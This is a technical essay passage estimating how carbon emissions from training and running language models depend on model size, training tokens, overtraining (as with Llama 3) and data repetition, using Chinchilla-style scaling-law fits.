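If emissions are proportional to 6ND, training to a given loss emits the least carbon at the compute-optimal split between model size and dataset size. If another split reached the same loss with less compute, the developer could use the remaining compute to lower the loss further, so the original split would not have been compute-optimal. Other model sizes can reach the same loss, but training them emits more carbon. The Chinchilla loss formula gives an estimate of how much more.

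### Deriving the penalty

In the formula L = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β, the best split between model size N and dataset size D occurs when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Suppose a developer makes the model k times the best size and multiplies the number of training tokens by m to compensate. The size term is then multiplied by k^(−α) and the data term by m^(−β). Setting the new sum equal to the old one and dividing by the data term gives:

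**m^(−β) = 1 + (β/α) × (1 − k^(−α))**

Compute, and therefore carbon, is multiplied by k × m. This factor doesn't depend on the constants A, B and L0, so the penalty is the same for every target loss. The table's values are calculated from a fitted formula rather than measured in experiments. They use the exponents from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The last column also assumes that the best split is 18 tokens per parameter, as it is near Chinchilla's budget.

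| Model size (best = 1) | Training tokens (best = 1) | Carbon (best = 1) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 | 14 | 6,500 |
| 0.25 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 1.26 | 93 |
| 0.75 | 1.38 | 1.03 | 34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.59 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 2.45 | 0.7 |

Emissions change little near the best model size, the one that reaches the target loss with the least carbon. Training a model half that size emits 26% more carbon, and training one twice that size emits 15% more. Below half the best size, emissions rise steeply. At 14.6% of the best size, the size term alone equals the target's entire reducible loss, so no amount of text is enough to reach the target. Data has a similar limit, since even an infinitely large model would need 14% of the tokens used at the best size.

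### The penalty in megawatt-hours and tons

Porian and colleagues put Chinchilla's training compute at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. The best split of that budget under the refitted formula is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. This training run would use 576 MWh and emit 219 tCO2e on A100s drawing 400 W at 40% utilisation, with a PUE of 1.1 and a grid emitting 0.38 kg/kWh.

A model with half as many parameters would need 3.4 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would use 725 MWh and emit 276 tCO2e, which is 57 tons more. A model a quarter of the best size would need 24 trillion tokens, and training it would emit 977 tCO2e.

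Differences in hardware and location can easily outweigh a 26% penalty. *CarbonScaling* (Jiang and Chen, 2025) assumes H100s with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and a rated power of 700 W, and a grid carbon intensity of 0.127 kg/kWh. With the same PUE and 40% utilisation as before, the half-size model would then emit 51 tCO2e, less than a quarter of what the best-sized model emits in the first setting.

The formula also gives rough penalties for large models trained on little text. It describes DeepMind's models and data, so it is less reliable for the other two models in the table.

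| Model | Parameters | Best size for the same loss | Best number of tokens | Compute used (best split = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 41 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 47 billion | 0.9 trillion | 2.0 |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 116 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.7 |

On the usual estimate of its emissions, the split accounts for about 215 of GPT-3's 552 tCO2e.

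*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a larger saving at PaLM's scale. It calculates that a Chinchilla split can match the best loss under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues with 1.75 times less compute at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 4 times less at PaLM's. With DeepMind's original constants, PaLM's actual split has a penalty of 2.9, so the choice of fit explains part of the gap. The rest may arise because the comparison takes its losses from two formulas fitted to different text.

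### How much the penalty depends on the fit

The penalty for using a model size close to the best one varies little between studies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports exponents of 0.283 for parameters and 0.435 for tokens, from models with 14 to 600 million parameters trained on a newer collection of text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) derived their own penalty formula from a law that uses the number of updates instead of the number of tokens.

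| Fit | A quarter of the best size | Half | Double | Four times | Smallest possible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.5 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 15% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 2.9 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.53 | 10% |
| Qin and colleagues | 5.5 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 17% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Impossible | 1.39 | 1.16 | 1.61 | 29% |

The 2020 study was wrong about the best model size for large compute budgets, but its estimate of the extra compute needed at other sizes is close to the refit's. The study found that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most about 20% more compute. The refit gives 12% more at 0.6 times the best size and 19% more at 2.2 times.

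The fits differ much more for very small models, where the penalty depends on how close the size term is to the whole reducible loss. The 4.5-fold penalty at a quarter of the best size is therefore unreliable. The lowest estimate among the four fits is 2.9-fold, while at least one fit implies that a model of that size cannot reach the target loss.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered 115 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the best model size grows as about C^0.50, close to the C^0.51 from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Both results require α and β to be nearly equal.

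### How carbon grows with ambition

Choosing a lower target loss costs far more than choosing a slightly wrong model size. Along the optimal path, the size and data terms stay in fixed proportion, so halving the reducible loss means halving both. This multiplies the parameters by 2^(1/α), or 7.3, and the tokens by 2^(1/β), or 6.7. Compute and carbon rise by a factor of 49. In general:

**compute ∝ (reducible loss)^−(1/α + 1/β)**

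The refitted exponents give a power of −5.6 and a factor of 49. DeepMind's original exponents give a factor of 88, and those of Qin and colleagues give 57. Lowering both refitted exponents by one standard error (0.02) gives a factor of 61, and raising both by the same amount gives 40.

In the first setting above, halving the reducible loss would raise emissions from 219 to about 10,700 tCO2e. The total loss would fall by only 4%, from 1.97 to 1.90, because most of it is irreducible.

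Jiang and Chen simulate very large models and find that loss follows a power law in carbon emissions, with about the same exponent as if every chip ran at peak speed. The constant term in their loss formula is only 0.1, compared with 1.7 to 1.8 in the fits to DeepMind's data, so their curve keeps falling where the real loss would probably level off. They describe emissions as growing exponentially with model size, but a power law grows much more slowly.

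All of these growth factors are extrapolations. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would take nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the largest of DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments. *Ambiguous Fits* shows how uncertain such forecasts are. It fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four sets of published training runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind data, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for one target loss, depending on the set of runs. Better fitting software would narrow the range, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

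### If energy is not proportional to N × D

The penalty table assumes that doubling the parameters and doubling the tokens raise energy use equally. Suppose instead that energy is proportional to N^p × D^q. Raising N by 1% then takes about p% more energy and lowers the loss by 1% of α × A/N^α. Raising D by 1% takes q% more energy and lowers the loss by 1% of β × B/D^β. At the split with the lowest energy use, both must lower the loss equally per unit of energy:

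**(α × A/N^α) ÷ p = (β × B/D^β) ÷ q**

If p is below q, adding parameters lowers the loss with less carbon than adding text, so the best model is larger and trains on less text. The reverse holds if p is above q. Only the ratio of p to q affects the split between parameters and text, so the table fixes q at 1. Its values are calculated with the refitted exponents for the same target loss.

| p | Best size (6ND split = 1) | Best number of tokens (6ND split = 1) | Energy saved by moving |
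|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.95 | 0.58 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 0.7% |
| 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.03 | Under 0.1% |
| 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.7% |

The first row uses the elasticity of the smallest OLMo models, and the third row uses the elasticity of Olmo 3 between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The second row matches the earlier example of widening a model with a long context. The carbon-optimal and compute-optimal splits are therefore practically the same for models of the size that developers usually release. A developer of very small models could save some energy by making them larger.

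If p and q are equal but above 1, the best split stays the same, but the same cut in loss requires a larger increase in energy. This happens when a developer adds chips to finish larger runs by the same deadline. With the elasticity of 1.15 estimated earlier for a simple sharded layout, halving the reducible loss would take 87 times the energy instead of 49 times. With tensor parallelism and an elasticity of 1.01, it would take 51 times.

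### Does 10% better performance need 329% more carbon?

*Position* (Goel, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) argues that researchers should concentrate on smaller models, in part because it calculates that improving performance by 10% takes 329% more carbon. The paper assumes that emissions are proportional to N × D and uses the 2020 law in which the loss falls as N^−0.08, so emissions scale as the loss to the power −12.5. It then treats performance as a linear function of the loss and concludes that performance grows as emissions to the power 0.08.

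The arithmetic gives 1.1^12.5 = 3.29, so emissions would be 3.29 times as high, which is 229% more. The derivation has larger problems:

- The exponent of 0.08 describes models with as much training text as they can use, but the emissions calculation lets only N grow. A developer who follows the 2020 law for efficient training also adds text, and the loss then falls as C^−0.050.
- A linear link between performance and loss has a constant term and a negative slope. Goel and colleagues drop the constant, which makes performance proportional to the loss itself, and then lose a minus sign so that performance rises with emissions.
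- The 2020 law has no irreducible loss.

The result changes completely with the choice of law and of what has to improve:

| What falls by a factor of 1.1 | Emissions (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Loss, with more parameters only, as Goel and colleagues assume | 3.3 |
| Loss, along the efficient path of Kaplan and colleagues | 6.7 |
| Reducible loss, along the optimal path of the refit | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla's total loss, by the refit | Impossible |

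The last case is impossible because dividing Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 by 1.1 gives 1.79, which is below the irreducible 1.82.

Goel and colleagues also say that they validate the linear growth of emissions empirically, but their charts plot estimates, apparently made with the LLMCarbon formulas, so the straight lines follow from the method. They are right that each improvement causes more emissions than the last, but the 329% figure should not be used.

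### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers want models that answer questions and write code, and low average loss matters mainly as a sign of those abilities. Comparing models' training emissions at equal loss is therefore useful only if models with equal loss are about equally capable.

Good evidence supports this when the data and training method stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text depends almost entirely on its loss on text like its training data, not on how long it trained. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tended to get the same benchmark scores if their losses were equal. Qin and colleagues also report that benchmark scores improved as loss improved across their training settings.

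The best model size for a given compute budget depends on the skill being measured. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured their loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions and coding tasks. For the same compute, the models that did best on factual questions were larger than those with the lowest average loss, while the models that did best on code were smaller and had trained on more text. Part of the difference came from the mix of training data, but factual knowledge still favoured larger models when each skill had the same share of the data. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more parameters.

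A small model trained on a lot of text may therefore match a larger one's average loss but store fewer facts. This hardly changes the carbon calculation near the best size. In the smallest experiments, changing the validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, shifted the best parameter count by more than 30%, and changing the mix of training data shifted it by almost 50%. By the penalty table's formula, training a model that is 1.5 times too large or too small for its purpose emits only 5% to 7% more carbon.

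Changes in training method can improve a model's results without lowering its loss or adding parameters or tokens. *Nexus* (2026) describes a method that improved benchmark results for models of up to 2.3 billion parameters while leaving the loss almost unchanged. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Some models with a higher loss before further training on specific tasks did better afterward than models with a lower loss.

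Benchmark scores are also hard to predict from the loss. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the validation text could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a given task. Equal loss is therefore a poor basis for comparing models trained on different data.

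Task scores are hard to predict from loss partly because the loss is averaged over tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts scores on 66 tasks from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, 44% less than the error of the usual method based on average loss, which implies about 3.6 points for the usual method.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoid the loss entirely. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a formula directly to accuracy, Q, on 12 benchmarks, after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

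**−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β**

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they used a simpler version that depends only on compute. It predicted the scores of larger models to within 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points for predictions that estimated the loss first. These results look more orderly than those of Lourie and colleagues, partly because the formula allows scores to improve along an S-shaped curve and the researchers left out scores close to chance when fitting it.

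The formula has the same form as the Chinchilla one, so each benchmark has its own best split between model size and data, and its own penalty for departing from that split. The formula also shows why no single percentage can describe how much more carbon better performance requires. If −log Q falls with compute as fast as the reducible loss does in the refit, a 10% relative improvement would take 3.2 times the carbon when raising a score from 60% to 66%, but 23 times when raising one from 80% to 88%.

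## Llama 3: small models trained on far more data

The compute-optimal split minimises the carbon from training, but a popular model can emit more carbon in use than it did in training. Running a trained model, called inference, needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations instead of 6N. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save carbon overall by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal.

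Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. *Llama 3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, puts the compute-optimal amount for this model at about 200 billion tokens, so Meta used about 75 times as much. According to the article, Meta acknowledged that larger models could match its smaller ones with less training compute, but explained its choice by saying that people generally prefer small models because they are more efficient to run.

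### From 1 trillion tokens to 40 trillion

The table covers four generations of Meta's smaller models. The figures for the first three generations come from *LLaMA*, *Llama 2* and Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*. Those for the two Llama 4 models come from Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which reproduces Meta's data. Llama 4 models are mixtures of experts, so the table uses their active parameters. Compute is 6ND.

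| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) | tCO2e | kg CO2e per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 4.2 × 10²² | 14 | 0.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² | 31 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 420 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 1,294 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 645 | 0.29 |
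| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,353 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,354 | 0.33 |

Token counts understate the growth in training text between Llama 2 and Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a new tokenizer that averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 with Llama 2's. Each token therefore covers 24% more text for about the same computation. Llama 4's tokens are harder to compare because they also represent images and video.

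The two Llama 4 models have the same number of active parameters, so comparing them is a rough test of the effect of dataset size. Scout was trained on 1.8 times as many tokens as Maverick, and training it produced 2.1 times the emissions. Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters (400 billion against 109 billion), but this did not raise its emissions per operation.

Other open models from 2025 were also trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio is about 860 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 190 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 210 for the largest Apertus. Developers often train every model in a family on the same amount of text, which gives the smallest models the highest ratios.

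### Why emissions rose faster than compute

Training Llama 3.1 8B took 8.6 times as much compute as training Llama 2 7B but emitted 13.5 times as much carbon. Meta's figures for GPU-hours, power and emissions show where the difference comes from.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²³ | 8.6 |
| GPU-hours | 184,320 (A100) | 1,460,000 (H100) | 7.9 |
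| Assumed power per GPU (W) | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |
| Speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | 127 | 137 | 1.08 |
| PUE × carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.97 |
| Emissions (tCO2e) | 31 | 420 | 13.5 |

The main cause is that the newer GPUs have 1.75 times the rated power but did only 8% more arithmetic per second. The grid and the data centre hardly matter. Utilisation fell from 41% to 14% of the chips' peak speed, and counting attention would raise the newer model's figure to only 16% to 18%.

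This figure is suspiciously low. The same calculation gives 250 TFLOP/s for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 342 TFLOP/s for the 405-billion-parameter one. Meta trained the smaller models on a different network from the largest, but says it tuned both networks to perform equally well. The hours for the 8-billion-parameter model may include failed runs or experiments as well as the main run.

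Meta also assumed that each GPU drew its maximum 700 W throughout training, which gives 1,022 MWh of GPU energy and is probably an overestimate. At Olmo 3's measured energy per operation, the same training would use about 420 MWh and emit around 170 tCO2e on Meta's grid, 5.5 times Llama 2 7B's emissions. The reported 13.5-fold rise in emissions is therefore weak evidence that overtraining itself makes each operation more carbon-intensive.

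Meta's model card links to a description of its method, but the link leads to a paper on Google's emissions, as a user pointed out in the Hugging Face discussion *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*.

### Llama 3.1 405B: close to compute-optimal

Meta overtrained its smaller models but aimed for the compute-optimal size with its largest. To find that size, it trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. It then fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, as DeepMind had done for Chinchilla. The best number of tokens followed a power law in compute, C:

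**best D = 0.29 × C^0.53**

For a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta reports that the best split is 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. It chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 tokens per parameter. The loss curves were flatter around the optimum at larger budgets, so Meta expected small departures from it to make little difference.

The published constants give 10.5 trillion tokens and 605 billion parameters, which does not match Meta's result. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since the largest constants that round to 0.29 and 0.53 would give 14.3 trillion tokens. Meta also extrapolated far beyond its experiments, to a final compute budget 3,800 times the largest one it tested.

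Meta estimates that training the 405-billion-parameter model emitted 8,930 tCO2e, 21 times as much as training the 8-billion-parameter model, while using 53 times the compute. The larger model appears to have lower emissions per unit of compute mostly because hardware utilisation was unusually low when training the smaller one.

While the large model was training, each GPU ran at 430 TFLOP/s when 8,192 were used and at 400 when 16,384 were used. Meta attributes the drop to the smaller batch for each copy of the model, which was needed to keep the total batch the same. The whole-run average of 342 TFLOP/s is lower partly because it is calculated from 6ND, which leaves out attention. NVIDIA's operation count, which appears to include attention, is 9% higher and would raise the average to 373. Interruptions, including 148 that Meta attributes to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory, probably account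 for some of the remaining gap.

### Adding up training and use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the least compute over its whole lifetime:

**minimise 6 × N × D(training) + 2 × N × D(inference), at a fixed loss**

Here D(inference) is the number of tokens in all the prompts that users send and all the answers that the model produces. With the Chinchilla loss formula, the best split meets this condition:

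**α × A/N^α = (1 + D(inference) ÷ (3 × D(training))) × β × B/D(training)^β**

Without inference, this condition is the same as the one for training alone. Inference shifts the best split towards smaller models because each added parameter increases the compute needed for both training and use, while added text increases only the compute for training. No simple formula solves the condition in general, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

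In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead would reduce total compute by 17%. This result uses DeepMind's original constants, which overestimate how much training text is needed. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the larger model needs 260 billion training tokens and the smaller one 577 billion, and the reduction rises to 28%.

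The next table converts the refitted example to carbon. As in earlier sections, it assumes A100s running at 40% utilisation, which emit 0.37 kg per 10¹⁸ FLOP. It also assumes, for now, that inference is equally efficient.

| Tokens processed in use | 13 billion parameters (tCO2e) | 7 billion parameters (tCO2e) | Change with the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 9.0 | +19% |
| 100 billion | 8.5 | 9.5 | +12% |
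| 328 billion | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 2 trillion | 26.9 | 19.4 | −28% |
| 10 trillion | 104 | 61 | −41% |

The smaller model starts to save carbon after 328 billion tokens of use. This break-even point depends on the training penalty for choosing a model below the compute-optimal size. If a model has k times the best size and takes P times the training compute, then:

**break-even tokens = 3 × (best number of training tokens) × (P − 1) ÷ (1 − k)**

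A model at three quarters of the best size breaks even after processing 0.4 times the best number of training tokens. A model at half the best size breaks even after 1.6 times that number, and a model at a quarter of the best size after about 14 times, though the penalty for such a small model is very uncertain.

Llama 3.1 8B is in that uncertain range. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have 34 billion parameters and train on 0.64 trillion tokens, using 18% as much training compute as Llama 3.1 8B. Because the smaller Llama model needs less compute per token in use, it would make up the difference after processing about 11 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion by DeepMind's original constants. Neither set of constants was fitted to Meta's data, so these are only rough estimates of how much use would justify the extra training.

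In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider the method impractical because a developer must know the model's lifetime use before training it. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on a forecast of that use. The break-even formula makes the problem easier because a developer only needs to know whether use is likely to fall well above or well below the break-even point.

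Bian and colleagues also show that parameter count alone does not determine how efficiently a model runs. In their tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced more tokens per second than Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers but is less than half the size. They also changed the shape of a 3-billion-parameter model, making it up to 42% faster than Meta's Llama 3.2 of the same size and slightly more accurate. A developer can therefore save some inference energy without overtraining.

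### Inference is less efficient than training

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them unless it is serving many users at once.

Sardana and colleagues account for this in a second calculation, which estimates cost in dollars. They assume 50% utilisation for training and for reading prompts, but only 1% for writing answers. For a typical request with 70 tokens of input and 215 of output, the average operation takes 38 times as much chip time as a training operation. Storing the parameters as 8-bit numbers would reduce this to 19 times.

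Under these assumptions, overtraining starts to save money at much lower levels of use. For a model of 70-billion-parameter quality that processes 2 trillion tokens in use, the design that minimizes training compute uses 1.3% more compute over its lifetime than the best design, but costs 36% more. With five times as much use, the cheapest design has 21.5 billion parameters and trains on 27 trillion tokens, or about 1,260 per parameter.

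Morrison and colleagues measured the energy used for inference in their 2025 study. They ran each model on a single H100 and sent it 2,400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts averaged 225 to 250 tokens and answers 190 to 230. In one test the prompts all arrived at once, so the GPU could process many together. In the others they arrived at random times, averaging either eight or one per second.

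From these tests, the researchers calculated how many requests it would take for a model's inference emissions to equal its training emissions. (This is a different break-even point from the one between two model sizes.)

| Model | Training (tCO2e) | Requests, all at once | Requests, 8 per second | Requests, 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31 | 11.9 billion | 4.2 billion | 0.65 billion |
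| OLMo 2 7B | 52 | 20.9 billion | 7.7 billion | 1.05 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 101 | 22.1 billion | 12.8 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 420 | 276 billion | 59.5 billion | 9.1 billion |

For OLMo 2 7B, the answer ranges from 1 billion to 21 billion requests, depending on how many the GPU can process together. Each request took 20 times as much energy when requests arrived one per second as when all the prompts were sent at once. In the most efficient test, inference used about 1.5 times as much energy per operation as training did, and in the least efficient, about 30 times as much.

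Large services can reach these numbers quickly. Morrison and colleagues note that the largest providers produce up to hundreds of billions of tokens a day. At 100 billion tokens a day and 210 tokens per answer, OLMo 2 7B would pass 1.05 billion requests in just over two days and 20.9 billion in 44 days. Llama 3.1 8B would take about 19 months to reach 276 billion.

The counts are probably too high. The inference figures leave out the server's processor and memory, as well as the energy for keeping the model loaded between requests. They also appear to leave out the PUE of 1.2 that the training figures include, and adding it would lower the counts for OLMo 2 7B by a sixth. For the Llama models, the comparison uses rated power for training but measured power for inference. If training Llama 3.1 8B really emitted about 170 tCO2e, the model's highest count would fall from 276 billion to 112 billion.

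### The smaller model's advantage at low load

Measurements by Morrison and colleagues show that a smaller model saves a smaller share of inference energy when requests arrive slowly. When all the prompts arrived at once, OLMo 2 7B used 45% less energy than the 13-billion-parameter version. At eight requests per second it used 14% less, and at one per second 7% less. With so few requests, the GPU draws much of its power whichever model it is running. These results contradict an assumption in the cost calculation by Sardana and colleagues, in which inefficient inference makes small models far more attractive. They assume that utilisation does not depend on model size.

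Using these measurements in the earlier example changes the break-even point only moderately. If training takes about 0.6 kWh of GPU energy per 10¹⁸ FLOP, as it did for Olmo 3, training the smaller model requires an extra 2,400 kWh.

| How requests arrive | Energy saved per 2,400 requests (kWh) | Break-even requests | Break-even tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.015 | 380 million | 170 billion |
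| 8 per second | 0.008 | 710 million | 320 billion |
| 1 per second | 0.028 | 200 million | 90 billion |

Counting operations alone put the break-even point at 328 billion tokens. With measured inference, it comes up to about four times sooner, a far smaller change than the factor of 38 in chip time would suggest. These savings are small differences between rounded measurements, and the two OLMo models are not equally capable, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

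When given all the prompts at once, Llama 3.1 8B used 39% less energy than the slightly smaller OLMo 2 7B. Morrison and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's use of grouped-query attention, which reduces the data a model must keep in memory about earlier tokens.

### Does very long training keep working?

All these savings depend on a small model matching a larger one when trained on enough text. Sardana and colleagues tested this with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling and average benchmark scores kept improving up to the highest ratio, which only the smallest model reached. Between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, loss fell at a similar rate with each increase in compute.

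The researchers report no evidence of a critical size below which a model can never match a compute-optimal one. But their experiments cannot rule out such a size, because a model smaller than the minimum implied by the Chinchilla formula would also keep improving, without ever matching the compute-optimal model.

They also found that formulas fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of more text at extreme ratios. The fitted constants were unstable. The irreducible loss rose from 0.17 to 1.45 as they included longer runs. If the benefit is smaller than the formula predicts, a small model needs more training text than in the worked example, and the break-even point comes later.

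A model that has trained for very long could also be harder to fine-tune, in which case its low loss would overstate its value. The weight decay experiments in the previous section show that the model with the lower loss is not always better after further training.

Meta's results suggest that Llama 3 8B could still learn a good deal from new data. A short final stage of training on mathematics problems improved its scores on two related tests by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. But this stage was a continuation of pre-training, and Meta did not compare the model with one trained on less text, so the result is weak evidence about whether overtraining makes later fine-tuning harder.

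### Rebound and unused models

The lifetime calculation assumes that people use a small model as much as a large one. Sardana and colleagues note that people may use a smaller model of equal quality more because it responds faster. In the worked example, the smaller model saves 28% at 2 trillion tokens, but the saving disappears if its lower price or higher speed raises use to 3.4 trillion.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that something like this may already be happening, and point to Jevons' paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Small models have become efficient enough to run on phones and in many new products, where it is often impossible to process requests in large batches or wait for cleaner electricity. They do not measure how much of the additional use results from greater efficiency, so the size of the rebound is unknown.

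If few people run an overtrained model, its smaller size won't save enough carbon in use to make up for the extra carbon emitted in training. The widely downloaded models that Wang and colleagues studied make up only about 0.3% of the public models on Hugging Face. Many of the rest are copies or converted versions that needed no new training, so fewer training runs were wasted than this figure suggests. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model once and run it billions of times.

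Still, it would take 11 trillion tokens of use to justify Llama 3.1 8B's extra training, or 25 billion requests at about 450 tokens each. A model with the same training but only 5,000 downloads would need 5 million requests per download.

Meta argues that because it releases its models openly, other developers will not have to produce the same training emissions. This is true of developers who would otherwise have trained a comparable model. Most users would probably have chosen another existing model, so the open release avoids no training emissions in their case.

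## Training on repeated data when new text is scarce

Developers can train on more text instead of enlarging the model, and if they run out of new text, they can repeat what they have. Emissions scale with the total number of training tokens, D, including repeats, because a chip does the same arithmetic for a repeated token as for a new one. But a model learns less from text it has already seen, so how much it learns also depends on the number of unique tokens.

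High-quality text is already scarce relative to the largest training budgets. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet, but much of that text is poor. Heavy filtering of a 240-trillion-token web collection leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 20 trillion by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The gap is also widening. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite annual growth of 3% for web text and fourfold annual growth for training compute. When compute quadruples, compute-optimal training needs about twice as much text.

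### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference on training with repeated data. The researchers trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, using up to 1,500 passes over the same data. When they trained their largest model on four passes over 44 billion tokens, its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained on one pass over 178 billion tokens.

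That 0.5% difference matters more than it seems, because most of the loss is irreducible. By the researchers' constants, it is about 3.4% of the reducible loss, and a run on fresh text could have reached the same loss with about 17% less compute.

To describe repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla loss formula but replaced D with a smaller number, the effective data:

**effective data = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))**

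When a model trains on the same text repeatedly, each pass after the first is worth about 6% less than the one before. The 16th pass is worth 38% as much as the same amount of new text and the 40th only 8%, though both use as much electricity as the first. However many passes a developer makes, the data never counts for more than 16.4 times the number of unique tokens. A similar formula discounts parameters beyond the best number for a single pass, which is about one for every 20 unique tokens. These extra parameters never count for more than 5.3 times that best number.

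In these formulas, extra passes over the data can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model can overfit, learning the details of its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but left most such runs out of the fit.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by finding how much fresh text gives the same loss. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens then fell to half after a number of passes that depended on the training tokens per parameter:

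**passes at half value ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24**

This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300. Under the 2023 formula, repeated tokens would still be worth 87% as much as new ones after 5.5 passes, although the formula also discounts the parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, so the extra passes in those runs used more electricity and produced a worse model.

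Qin and colleagues found the opposite, that repeated text loses value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. They inferred that value from a fitted formula in which repetition can never do harm. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements are more convincing, because small errors in a fitted loss can greatly change the inferred value of a token.

### The extra carbon when unique text is capped

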